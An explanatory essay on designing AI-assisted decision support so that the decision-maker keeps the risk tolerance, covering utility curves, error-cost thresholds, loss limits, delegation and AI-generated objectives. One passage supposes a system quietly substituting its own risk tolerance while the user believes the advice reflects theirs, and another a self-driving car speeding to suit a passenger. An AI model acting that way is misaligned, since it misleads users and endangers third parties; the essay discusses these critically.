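# Using AI to design decision support while the decision-maker keeps the risk tolerance

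## What a decision is made of and what risk tolerance means

A decision support system informs or recommends a choice that a person still makes. Examples include a program that scores loan applications for a bank officer and a model that compares drilling sites for an oil company. IEEE's reference page *Decision Support System* traces the concept to Gorry and Scott Morton in the 1970s. They distinguished decisions that a computer can take over completely, decisions that need human deliberation alone, and decisions that benefit from a computer's help.

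The decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to choose. When the results of a choice are uncertain, the decision-maker has to settle how much chance of a bad outcome to accept for the chance of a better one, and this trade-off is their risk tolerance. A system that recommends one uncertain option over another nearly always relies on some level of risk tolerance, even if nobody specified it. The exception is when the recommended option turns out at least as well as the others whatever happens.

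AI can help build such a system. A language model (an AI system trained on text that answers questions, writes code and recommends actions) might program the calculations or suggest options nobody had listed. AI can also run inside the finished system, where a trained model estimates probabilities or a language model writes the recommendation. IEEE's *Decision support systems* describes current designs that embed machine-learning models alongside the older layers of data and formulas. Many projects will use AI both ways, but the two uses leave the risk tolerance in different places. An assumption made while building the system ends up in the code as a number or formula, which a reviewer can find before anyone relies on it, but when a language model composes the advice itself, the trade-off behind that advice may not appear in the code.

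### The parts of a decision

Suppose someone offers a small firm a project that would either gain it $100,000 or lose it $40,000. The firm's options are to accept or decline, and its objective, for now, is profit. If it accepts, the probability of each outcome is one half. Utilities measure how much each outcome is worth to the firm, on a numerical scale that decision theorists call a utility function. Finally, a rule combines the probabilities and utilities to rank the options.

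Other writers divide a decision into slightly different parts. Walls (2016), in *Whats a Good Decision*, lists information, alternatives, values and logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) takes the options as given and names a utility function, a probability function and a rule for aggregating them. Splitting Walls's "values" into objectives and utilities helps a designer because either can be wrong while the other is right. A system might have the right utility scale for profit and still leave out the owner's wish to avoid laying off staff.

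The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The utility scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale, because multiplying every utility by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the ranking of the options. A utility of 0.3 therefore means nothing on its own, and a system that displays one should convert it back into money or another unit the decision-maker recognizes.

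### Risk tolerance as the curve of a utility function

The project's average payoff is $30,000. A risk-neutral decision-maker values a gamble at its average, and would accept. A risk-averse one values it at less than the average. In expected utility theory, risk aversion about money comes from a utility function that flattens as it rises, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Analysts often use the exponential form:

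u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/ρ)

Here x is the gain or loss in dollars and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the risk tolerance, also in dollars. A larger ρ gives a straighter line and less caution. As O'Reilly's *Determining the Risk Tolerance* explains, an infinite ρ corresponds to risk neutrality and a negative one to risk-seeking. (With a negative ρ the formula for u needs its sign reversed, so that more money is still better.)

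To turn the result back into dollars, analysts compute the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone values exactly as much as the gamble. Its utility must equal the gamble's expected utility, so 1 − exp(−CE/ρ) = 1 − E[exp(−x/ρ)], where E means the probability-weighted average. Solving for CE gives:

CE = −ρ ln E[exp(−x/ρ)]

With ρ = $200,000, the exponential term is exp(−0.5), about 0.607, for the gain and exp(0.2), about 1.221, for the loss. Their average is 0.914, and its natural logarithm is −0.090. Multiplying by −$200,000 gives a certainty equivalent of about +$18,000, so the firm should accept the project. With ρ = $50,000, the two terms are 0.135 and 2.226, and their average is 1.180. The certainty equivalent is about −$8,300, so this firm should decline the same project on the same forecast.

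| Risk tolerance ρ | Certainty equivalent of the project | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (risk-neutral) | $30,000 | Accept |
| $500,000 | $25,100 | Accept |
| $200,000 | $18,000 | Accept |
| $100,000 | $7,300 | Accept |
| $71,000 | About zero | Either |
| $50,000 | −$8,300 | Decline |

For this choice, the decision-maker only needs to know whether ρ is above or below the break-even value near $71,000. However, *Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Tolerance* shows that two investments can have more than one break-even value, so the better choice can switch and then switch back as ρ rises. The same paper proves that there is at most one break-even value when every risk-seeking decision-maker would prefer the same investment. The choice between the project and declining meets this condition, because every risk-seeker values the project at more than its average, which is positive.

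Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, cites interviews in which Howard, a decision analyst, typically found that top executives had a risk tolerance, ρ, of about one-sixth of the book value of their firm's equity. On that ratio, $200,000 would suit a firm with $1.2 million of equity and $50,000 a firm with $300,000. The ratio describes executives' answers and is not a reason for any particular firm to adopt it. In some software, the user sets ρ. The statistics company SAS documents an oil-drilling example in which the user enters a risk tolerance of $700,000. The well then has a certainty equivalent of −$13,580, so the advice is not to drill.

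With the exponential form, u(x) never rises above 1 however large the gain, so a big enough loss outweighs any prize. With ρ = $50,000, the firm should refuse the project even if its gain were a billion dollars, because the certainty equivalent would still be below −$5,300. But the same firm should accept a one-tenth share of the original project, which is an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $4,000. That share is worth about +$2,500 to the firm, so a system that offers only "accept" and "decline" would miss the best option.

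Extreme caution at high stakes is a wider problem for expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Rabin about someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If that person maximizes expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. A value of ρ inferred from small bets can therefore produce absurd advice about large ones.

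### Risk tolerance as an error-cost ratio

Many systems either raise an alarm or stay silent, without using dollars or curves. They can miss a real case or give a false alarm. For these systems, the decision-maker's attitude to risk is expressed as an error-cost ratio, which is how many times worse they consider a miss than a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that the case is real, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper course once p exceeds the value at which the two are equal:

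p* = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

This p* is the decision threshold, the probability above which the system or person acts. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6, so it is right to act when the probability is above about 17%. At ten to one, the threshold falls to 1/11. The threshold depends only on this ratio. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that even when correct decisions have good or bad consequences of their own, so that all four outcomes need a value, the decisions depend on a single free number.

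When nobody chooses a decision threshold, the software supplies one. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a widely used programming library, notes that the default for a binary classifier is 0.5. That is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The tutorial uses German credit data in which approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. A comment in its code cites Elkan and gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6. The mistake is easy to make because odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of 1/6.

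The tutorial then searches for the cut-off that performs best on the data and finds 0.02, which reduces the total cost on test cases from 232 units to 134. Given enough data, a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen, should do best with a cut-off near 1/6. The 0.02 result therefore probably reflects poor calibration or a small sample (the dataset has 1,000 applicants). If it were taken to express the bank's values, it would mean that a bad loan is 49 times as costly as a lost customer, a ratio the bank never stated. Keeping the probability estimate and the cost ratio separate avoids this confusion.

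The costs also need a common baseline. Elkan criticizes the table that comes with the same credit data because it assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged either way. That flaw distorts the totals but happens to leave the threshold at 1/6. A worse mistake is to count the forgone profit twice, as a cost of refusing and as a gain from approving. This moves the threshold to 2/7, so the bank approves borrowers it should refuse.

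The ratio can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, approving a payment loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is honest. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and costs $20 in annoyance if it is honest. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

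Doctors reached the same formula when working out when to treat a patient. Pauker and Kassirer set out the approach in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the threshold probability of disease, above which treatment is better, as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. B/H is the error-cost ratio. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm relative to the disease's. Suppose a drug harms 2% of those who take it and halves a complication that affects 20% of untreated patients. A patient who considers the two harms equally bad should take the drug if the probability of disease is above 20% (0.02 divided by 0.5 × 0.2). For a patient who considers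 the drug's harm twice as bad, the same trial data give a threshold of 40%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, the chance of that event is counted twice, first as the probability of disease and again as the damage from leaving it untreated. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold for the event itself. With the figures above, that threshold is 4% for the first patient and 8% for the second.

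Adding an option can change the form of the answer. When a diagnostic test is available, Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the higher one, and tests in between.

### Risk tolerance as a limit

Boards and regulators often express their tolerance as a boundary, such as "no more than a 1% chance of losing $50,000". Formally, the probability of losing at least L must not exceed α. Banks use a similar measure called value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability.

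The project passes the limit just quoted, since it can never lose more than $40,000. If the limit were set at $40,000 instead, the project would fail by a wide margin, because it has a 50% chance of losing that much and the limit allows only 1%. The size of the possible gain makes no difference in either case. A limit also doesn't take into account how far a loss exceeds it, so a venture with a 0.9% chance of losing $10 million would pass. It also matters whether the limit applies to each venture or to all of them together, because ten independent ventures that each carry a 1% chance of a serious loss carry, between them, nearly a 10% chance of at least one.

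A limit separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, but choosing among the acceptable ones requires a separate rule. If the system picks the option with the highest average payoff, it is risk-neutral within the limit, which the board may never have agreed to.

*Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* connects loss limits to the exponential curve by interpreting ρ in terms of the largest loss someone would risk at a stated probability, however large the possible gain. If L is the most you would risk losing at a chance of 1 in 20, your ρ is about L/3. This follows from the certainty-equivalent formula. When the gain is unlimited, the favorable outcomes drop out of the average, and the break-even point is ρ = L/ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the loss. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. At a 1% chance the divisor is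 about 4.6, so a ρ of $50,000 corresponds to a maximum loss of about $230,000. This maximum applies only when the possible gain is enormous, and the same decision-maker would refuse many smaller risks that offered too little in return. No value of ρ can fully express a board's limit if the board means it as an absolute ban.

### Attitudes to risk beyond the utility function

Some theorists doubt that a utility curve captures everything people mean by caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to represent both preferences with the same flattening utility curve.

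Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, represents the second drinker's attitude with a separate function, r. Her risk-weighted utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less than they do in expected utility. For the project, if each dollar is worth as much as the last, r(p) = p² gives −$40,000 + 0.25 × $140,000 = −$5,000, so this decision-maker also declines.

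The same refusal can have two explanations that lead to different advice later, and a system with a single field for ρ cannot represent both. If each decision-maker is offered a tenth of the project, the firm with ρ = $50,000 accepts, but Buchak's decision-maker values the share at −$500 and declines again, as they would at any scale.

Buchak argues that such preferences are rational. Critics cited by the encyclopedia object that people who follow these rules may turn down free information, or make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway, which would be awkward in a system that advises on decisions in several stages. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the theory.

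Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, find no consensus on which theory best describes real people, but they favor recording utilities and risk attitudes separately. One of their examples is a diner who likes a fashionable restaurant but avoids it because she may not get a table. Another diner avoids it because he dislikes the food. Merging utility and risk attitude into a single score would hide this difference, and one of the diners would get bad advice if the restaurant began taking reservations.

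## Dividing the work between AI and the decision-maker

A natural division is for AI to estimate what will happen and for the decision-maker to decide how much each outcome matters. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) formally model a similar division in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and they argue that recent advances in AI are advances in prediction. They use "judgment" to mean the effortful process of working out the payoff of each action in each situation that might arise.

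In this sense, a bank exercises judgment when it works out the costs in Elkan's fraud example. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a medical case in which software estimates from a scan that a liver mass has a 33.3% chance of being malignant. By the threshold formula, a biopsy is right at that probability if missing a cancer is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and the scan contains no information about how the two compare.

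### When prediction and judgment need each other

The model has two states of the world and two actions. The safe action has a payoff of S in either state. The risky action has a payoff of R or r, where r < S < R. The decision-maker doesn't know at first which payoff the risky action would have in each state, and has to think to find out.

Suppose a firm can renew a contract worth $60,000 or enter a new market. A regulation may or may not pass, with equal probability. In each case entry might be worth $100,000 or nothing, and before thinking it through the owner considers these equally likely and independent. If thinking costs nothing, the average payoffs are:

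| What the owner has | What the owner does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor judgment | Renews | $60,000 |
| A perfect forecast of the regulation | Renews | $60,000 |
| Judgment about both cases | Enters only if entry pays in both | $70,000 |
| Forecast and judgment | Enters if entry pays in the forecast case | $80,000 |

The forecast is worthless alone because the owner still doesn't know whether entry pays. With judgment, it is worth $10,000.

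Thinking takes time, though, and in the model delay reduces the payoff. If thinking through one case reduces the payoff by more than 25%, it isn't worth doing even with a forecast. As that loss falls from 25% to about 6%, the value of the forecast rises from nothing to about $11,700. In this range prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that an improvement in one makes the other more valuable. Once the loss drops below about 6%, the owner would think through both cases without a forecast, and the forecast's value falls back toward $10,000.

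Better prediction also changes which kind of judgment is useful. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish spotting hidden opportunities from spotting hidden costs. Without a forecast, the decision-maker chooses the safe action, so only finding a hidden opportunity in the risky action can change the choice. When a reliable forecast favors the risky action, only finding a hidden cost can change it. Someone reviewing an AI recommendation to take a risk should therefore spend most of their effort looking for costs the system left out.

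This model alone doesn't show that people should set the risk tolerance. Its decision-maker maximizes the average payoff, so any aversion to risk must already be included in the payoffs. If the payoffs are in dollars, the owner also needs a risk tolerance, ρ. "Judgment" also mixes facts with values. AI may be able to answer the factual question of what a biopsy does to patients, but how much a particular patient minds it depends on that patient.

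The mixture is plainer in a later version of the model. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) represent a physician's "payoff judgment" by the probability that the physician can identify a treatment for the diagnosed disease, which is medical knowledge that an AI system could supply. They also find that payoff judgment doesn't always complement AI. People put in less effort when they have a tool, and better payoff judgment makes the tool more valuable only if the chance of success still goes up. In one version of their model, people cut their effort until the chance of success is the same as it was without the tool.

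### Machines that learn judgment

Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 model assumes that only humans can exercise judgment, on the grounds that AI had no way to work out humans' utility functions. They had already described how that could change. When a person overrides a recommendation because of a hidden drawback, the override becomes training data. After enough overrides, the machine can predict when the person would object and stop recommending the risky action in similar cases.

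They list three obstacles: some decisions are too rare to provide enough examples, some people will withhold necessary information to protect privacy, and workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. Rarity is a particular problem for risk tolerance, because the decisions where it matters most, such as whether to risk the company on a merger, may come up only once in a career.

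AI can now learn something about people's preferences from their behavior. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing an AI agent that learned from people's choices with one that worked from their stated preferences. About three-quarters of the subjects communicated their preferences at least as effectively through their choices as by stating them. A designer therefore can't assume that AI is unable to learn about the decision-maker's values.

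### Three claims about AI and risk tolerance

People who want humans to set the risk tolerance may say that AI cannot set it, should not, or has no authority to. Better AI would affect these claims differently.

AI can produce a risk tolerance, and even scikit-learn's default classification threshold implies one. Whether AI can predict a particular person's tolerance depends on its abilities and data, and the claim that it can't is getting weaker.

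The claim is much stronger if it means that nobody can derive a tolerance from the facts of the decision. With the same forecast, the earlier project (a gain of $100,000 or a loss of $40,000) suited a firm with ρ = $200,000 but not one with ρ = $50,000. Better forecasts can make these disagreements less common. A risk-neutral owner and one with ρ = $50,000 should both accept the project if its chance of success is above about 59%, and both should decline if it is below about 29%. Between those figures they should choose differently, however accurate the probability is.

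Improving the AI does not remove that gap unless it makes outcomes certain. The argument would fail if one attitude to risk were correct for everybody, since a capable enough AI might then work it out. Some theorists hold that rational people are risk-neutral about value itself. But even on their view, the value of an extra dollar differs from person to person, so the decision-maker would still have to supply the curve that relates money to value.

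The claim that AI should not supply a risk tolerance is a moral one, and whether it still holds as AI improves depends on why risk attitudes matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious saver who learns that a financial adviser secretly gambled their retirement savings and won, leaving them slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If caution is only a strategy for getting money, the saver has lost nothing they value. On this view, an AI with a better strategy might serve people better than their own caution does, and the case against letting it set the risk tolerance would weaken as AI improved. But many people object to the gamble itself, whatever it paid, and making the AI better at gambling would not address their objection.

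Authority comes from ownership, office, law or consent, not from skill. A clerk who always guesses correctly how the board will vote still can't cast the vote, and an AI that predicted the board's risk tolerance perfectly would likewise have no authority to set it. A change in the law or a decision by the board could give the AI that authority.

An argument about accountability often accompanies this one, but it is less durable. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish causing an outcome from being accountable for it, which requires understanding whether the action was right or wrong. In 2024 they did not expect AI systems to meet that standard soon, but that judgment could go out of date if AI abilities improve. For now, responsibility tends to fall on people and organizations. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that contradicted company policy, a Canadian tribunal held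 the airline to the promise.

A decision-maker can also lose control of decisions while keeping formal authority over them. Agrawal and colleagues model a person with formal authority over many decisions and limited attention. That person does best by concentrating on the decisions where judgment matters most and letting the machine's prediction settle the rest. The machine then has what the researchers call real authority over those remaining decisions, including some that the person's input would have improved.

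Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after alerting its human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before impact. They warn developers against asking users to approve an AI's plan at the last second, because genuine endorsement requires information, attention and time. In a decision support system, clicking "approve" is very little evidence of endorsement if the user has to clear hundreds of recommendations in a few hours.

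### A copy of the user or a ready-made tool

If a system must apply some attitude to risk, its designers have to decide where that attitude comes from. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer two models. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is designed to produce good outcomes, and its developers set or constrain its risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues meant these models for AI that acts on its own, but designers of a system that only makes recommendations face the same choice when it ranks the options.

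A proxy is easiest to justify when the AI speaks in someone's name. An assistant that sends a person's emails and arranges their meetings misrepresents them if it takes risks they never would. A proxy also suits people who object to the risk itself, like the saver above. But it has to learn the user's attitude to risk accurately, which is difficult because measured preferences can shift depending on how people are asked.

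A tool doesn't need to learn anything about its user. Developers can test it, publish its record and offer several versions, much as pension plans offer a choice of funds. For an AI travel assistant, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. A user who picks the cautious version has chosen a risk tolerance without seeing a utility function. However, a short menu won't fit everyone.

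Many designs fall in between. An AI might copy its user's attitude except where that attitude is unreasonable, or start from a default and adapt partway toward the user's. Developers might also match the AI's attitude to that of the user's demographic group, or fix an attitude that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

Developers owe users a duty of care under any of these designs. They are negligent if they fail to find out what risks their system takes, and reckless if they know and don't take adequate precautions. Clatterbuck and colleagues infer that developers should test how different risk attitudes perform before release. They also ask whether a responsible company could offer a financial assistant so risk-seeking that it puts all of a customer's money into lottery tickets, even if the customer wants one.

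Developers also need a default for users whose attitude to risk they don't know. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude within reason until they learn otherwise. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but can have the belts repaired and arrive late without asking. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this approach counts the harm of exposing people to losses but neglects the harm of depriving them of gains. An overcautious financial planner can cost a client years of income. Preferring the cautious default is already a form of risk aversion, so developers can't treat it as neutral.

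Third parties complicate the proxy model further. Suppose a passenger hates being late, and a self-driving car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. Speeding would reflect the passenger's caution about lateness, but it would endanger everyone else on the road. Those people never agreed to the risk, and the passenger can't accept it on their behalf. This is a strong reason for limits that no user can switch off.

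### One decision or thousands

The right attitude to risk may also depend on how many decisions the system will make. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether an AI should stand in for the individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many copies at once. In one of her cases, a rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

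That choice looks different to a designer whose software will face it a hundred times. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% probability of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that, from the designer's position, the software should be risk-neutral in each case. Copying individual users' caution will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall, but adopting the designer's view gives companies or governments control over choices on which reasonable people differ.

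The firm's project shows how this can go wrong in a formula. With ρ = $50,000, the exponential formula values a hundred independent projects of the same kind at a hundred times the figure for one, or about −$830,000. Yet together those projects would gain $3 million on average, with about a 1 in 160,000 chance of an overall loss. An owner could reasonably refuse one project and accept a hundred, but no single ρ describes those preferences. Thoma notes that such preferences are common and hard to reconcile with expected utility theory.

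When someone faces a one-off choice and will bear most of the consequences, the proxy model seems the better starting point, with limits to protect others. A bank that scores thousands of loans is closer to Thoma's designer, so it should decide how much risk it wants across all the loans before anyone sets a tolerance for each one.

### When the person's attitude is mistaken

One objection to deferring to the decision-maker's risk tolerance is that people are often bad at handling risk. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume human judgment is accurate in their model, although psychologists have documented many biases. If a decision-maker's caution comes from an error, decision support that copies the caution will reproduce the error.

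AI can correct a decision-maker's factual mistakes, but not every cautious choice rests on one. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the brokerage Charles Schwab for three hypothetical portfolios from 1970 to 2014. In the conservative one, $10,000 grew to $389,519, with a largest loss of 14% along the way. In the aggressive one, it grew to $892,028, with a largest loss of 44.4%. A saver who chose the conservative portfolio because they believed it would grow faster made a factual mistake. A saver who has seen both sets of figures and still doesn't want to live through a 44% fall hasn't made a mistake that any forecast could reveal.

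A person's attitudes to risk can conflict. Someone may be cautious about both individual investments and being poor in old age, but the safest investments make a poor retirement more likely. The AI can point this out and estimate how much more likely. It can't defer to both attitudes, and it has no factual basis for choosing between them, so the person has to decide which matters more.

These replies don't cover attitudes that endanger other people or would ruin the person who holds them. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but can refuse to help. A decision support system can likewise refuse to recommend something outside its limits, as long as it tells the user it is applying a limit. If it quietly substituted a more sensible risk tolerance, the user would wrongly believe that the advice reflected their own.

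### Delegating the choice of tolerance

A harder objection is that a person may not want to choose a risk tolerance. They might tell the AI to pick a sensible one, as people do with fund managers. If the decision-maker has the authority to set the tolerance, it is hard to see why they can't delegate that choice, since delegating it is a use of that authority.

Delegating to AI can also improve outcomes. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares three forms of AI help in a negotiation: an adviser, a coach and a delegate that acts for the participant. The delegate produced the highest welfare, but when participants were asked which form they would want if they played again, 107 chose the adviser, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios, found a similar preference for letting AI do much of a task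 while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. The arrangements people preferred in these studies may not be the ones that serve them best.

People can also delegate based on false beliefs. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 82% of subjects delegated to whichever of two AI agents they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who chose the agent that worked from their stated preferences believed, on average, that it matched them better, when it actually did worse.

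Delegating the risk tolerance to an AI is legitimate, but a designer should be able to tell delegation from inattention. The decision-maker should know that they are handing over the tolerance as well as the calculations. They should see what the AI chose in terms they can recognize, such as "this setting means turning down an even chance of gaining $100,000 or losing $40,000", and be able to take the choice back. They also can't delegate authority they don't have, so a trustee who must invest cautiously for someone else still has that duty when an AI chooses the tolerance.

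### The division part by part

The role a designer assigns to a language model can change its outputs and the resulting decisions. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions supported by language models and identified 17 recurring patterns of human and AI roles. They found this effect when they compared patterns on real clinical cases. A designer who adopts the division below should therefore test it with the actual model and users.

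| Part of the decision | What AI may do | What the person must settle | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Suggest missing objectives and point out conflicts | Which objectives count | Facts alone don't determine what someone wants |
| Options | Propose and screen options | Which options are unacceptable | Some objections may not appear in the data |
| Probabilities | Estimate them and report how uncertain they are | Whether the estimates are good enough to rely on | Outcomes can show whether estimates were accurate, though building a model also involves value choices |
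| Consequences | Forecast costs, harms and benefits | Whether the forecast omits anything important | Hidden costs matter most when the forecast favors a risk |
| Utilities | Ask questions, infer values from past choices and check consistency | How much each consequence is worth | Past choices are evidence of values and may contain mistakes |
| Risk tolerance | Estimate it and show what different values imply | The value to use, or an explicit delegation | The same forecast can justify opposite choices |
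| Scope of the tolerance | Calculate results for one case and for many | Whether it applies to each case or to all of them together | A risk that is unwise once may be wise a hundred times |
| Limits that protect others | Predict who faces harm and flag breaches | Where the limits lie, within the law and any duties to those at risk | Users can't consent on behalf of third parties |
| Rule for ranking options | Apply several rules and show where they disagree | Which rule reflects their attitude | Theorists disagree about which rule is right |
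| Final choice | Recommend an option and explain the reasons | Whether to accept the recommendation | Predicting a decision doesn't confer the authority to make it |

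## Setting the objectives

A decision support system can compare options only on the objectives people give it. Value-focused thinking, a method the decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out in a 1992 book, begins with what the decision-maker wants and turns to the options afterwards. People write down everything they care about in the decision, then restate each item as an objective with a verb and an object, such as "avoid property damage". They use these objectives to invent options and later to compare them.

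*Rethinking Egress* (Averill, Peacock and Keeney, 2009) describes a large-scale use of the method. After federal investigators of the World Trade Center collapse called for better evacuation systems, about 40 experts, including architects, firefighters and sociologists, met for three days in 2008 to rethink how people get out of large buildings. They produced more than 400 ideas.

### Fundamental and means objectives

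People want a fundamental objective for its own sake and a means objective only because it serves another aim. Workshop participants settled on seven fundamental objectives. Two were to prevent deaths and injuries, one for occupants and one for firefighters and other responders. The other five were to limit property damage, disruption to the building's operations, cost, stress and grief. The means objectives included detecting fires faster, communicating better and shortening evacuation.

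Mixing the two kinds leads to double counting. Suppose a building's owner is comparing special evacuation elevators with a better alarm system, and gives safety and cost equal weight. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Objective | Evacuation elevators | Better alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent injuries | 80 | 50 |
| Minimize cost | 30 | 70 |
| **Average of these two** | **55** | **60** |
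| Minimize evacuation time | 90 | 40 |
| **Average of all three** | **67** | **53** |

Adding evacuation time as an objective reverses the ranking. The owner wants a fast evacuation only because it prevents injuries, and the injury scores already include that benefit. Counting it again raises safety's share of the total weight from one half to two thirds, although the owner's values haven't changed.

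A means objective can also conflict with the aim it serves. Averill and colleagues point out that rushing people out of a building could injure more of them. A system that rewards speed as a separate objective might still recommend rushing them.

The wording of an objective doesn't always show whether it is a means to something else or a fundamental objective, valued for its own sake. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of "increase my knowledge", which is a means for a student who only wants a higher salary and a fundamental objective for one who enjoys learning. An AI system that sorts someone's objectives therefore has to ask why each one matters to that person.

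### What people leave out

The main reason to use AI at this step is that people are bad at listing their own objectives. In the first of three studies by Bond and colleagues, 62 MBA students listed what would matter to them in choosing a business school. They then checked the relevant objectives on a prepared list of 28. On average they checked 13.6, of which 7.6 were missing from their own lists. When they ranked the objectives, 71% had left at least one of their top five off their own lists.

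More time didn't solve the problem. In the third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but they still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later checked. On a nine-point importance scale, they rated the missed objectives an average of 6.8 and the ones they had listed 7.4.

The students might have checked some objectives only because the prepared list suggested them. To test whether they were rating carefully, the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, about mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not endorsing everything they saw, but the list may still have influenced some of their choices.

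Keeney found a similar gap at Seagate Software, where he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 36% of them. The executives agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that such omissions lead to worse decisions, but a system cannot weigh an objective that nobody has entered.

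An AI assistant that starts by offering sample objectives may not help the decision-maker think of more. In Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, students who saw four sample objectives for choosing an MBA program did not list significantly more of their own than students who saw none. They also missed more of the objectives they later recognized as relevant (10.8 against 7.9). Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, which may have narrowed the students' thinking.

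Challenging people to add more objectives worked much better. In another experiment in the same paper, students who were simply asked to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Students who read that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives, and that they should add at least nine, added an average of 4.87. Across the experiment, students rated the additions about as important as their original objectives. An AI assistant can give the same challenge without suggesting any objectives, then show its own list afterwards.

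### How good AI-written objectives are

Simon and Siebert's *ChatGPT vs. Experts* compares AI-written objectives with those decision analysts had published for the same six decisions. The decisions were about evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, supplying energy to the US Department of Defense, planning cybersecurity, developing automated driving and choosing early-stage drug projects.

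Simon and Siebert used two prompts for each decision. The simple one asked for a set of objectives, each beginning with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed one added definitions of nine properties a good set should have and an instruction to leave out means objectives. They then scored each of the 12 resulting sets from 1 to 7 on each property, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the 108 scores.

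| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow the objectives | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | People can get the information needed to assess the options | 5 |
| Essential | Every objective is needed to find the best option | 3 |
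| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | Nothing important is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | People can judge results on one objective without knowing the results on the others | 2.75 |
| Concise | Very similar objectives appear as one | 2 |

Most of the individual objectives were usable, but the sets were poor. Nearly all contained 20 objectives, many of them means objectives. The detailed prompt barely helped, even though it explicitly ruled out means objectives. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six.

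Both evacuation sets scored 1.5 for completeness. They left out the building's operations, the risk to responders and the effect on friends and relatives, all of which the 2008 workshop had considered fundamental. Keeney thought both lists were "better than most individuals could create" but said that neither should be used for a quality decision analysis.

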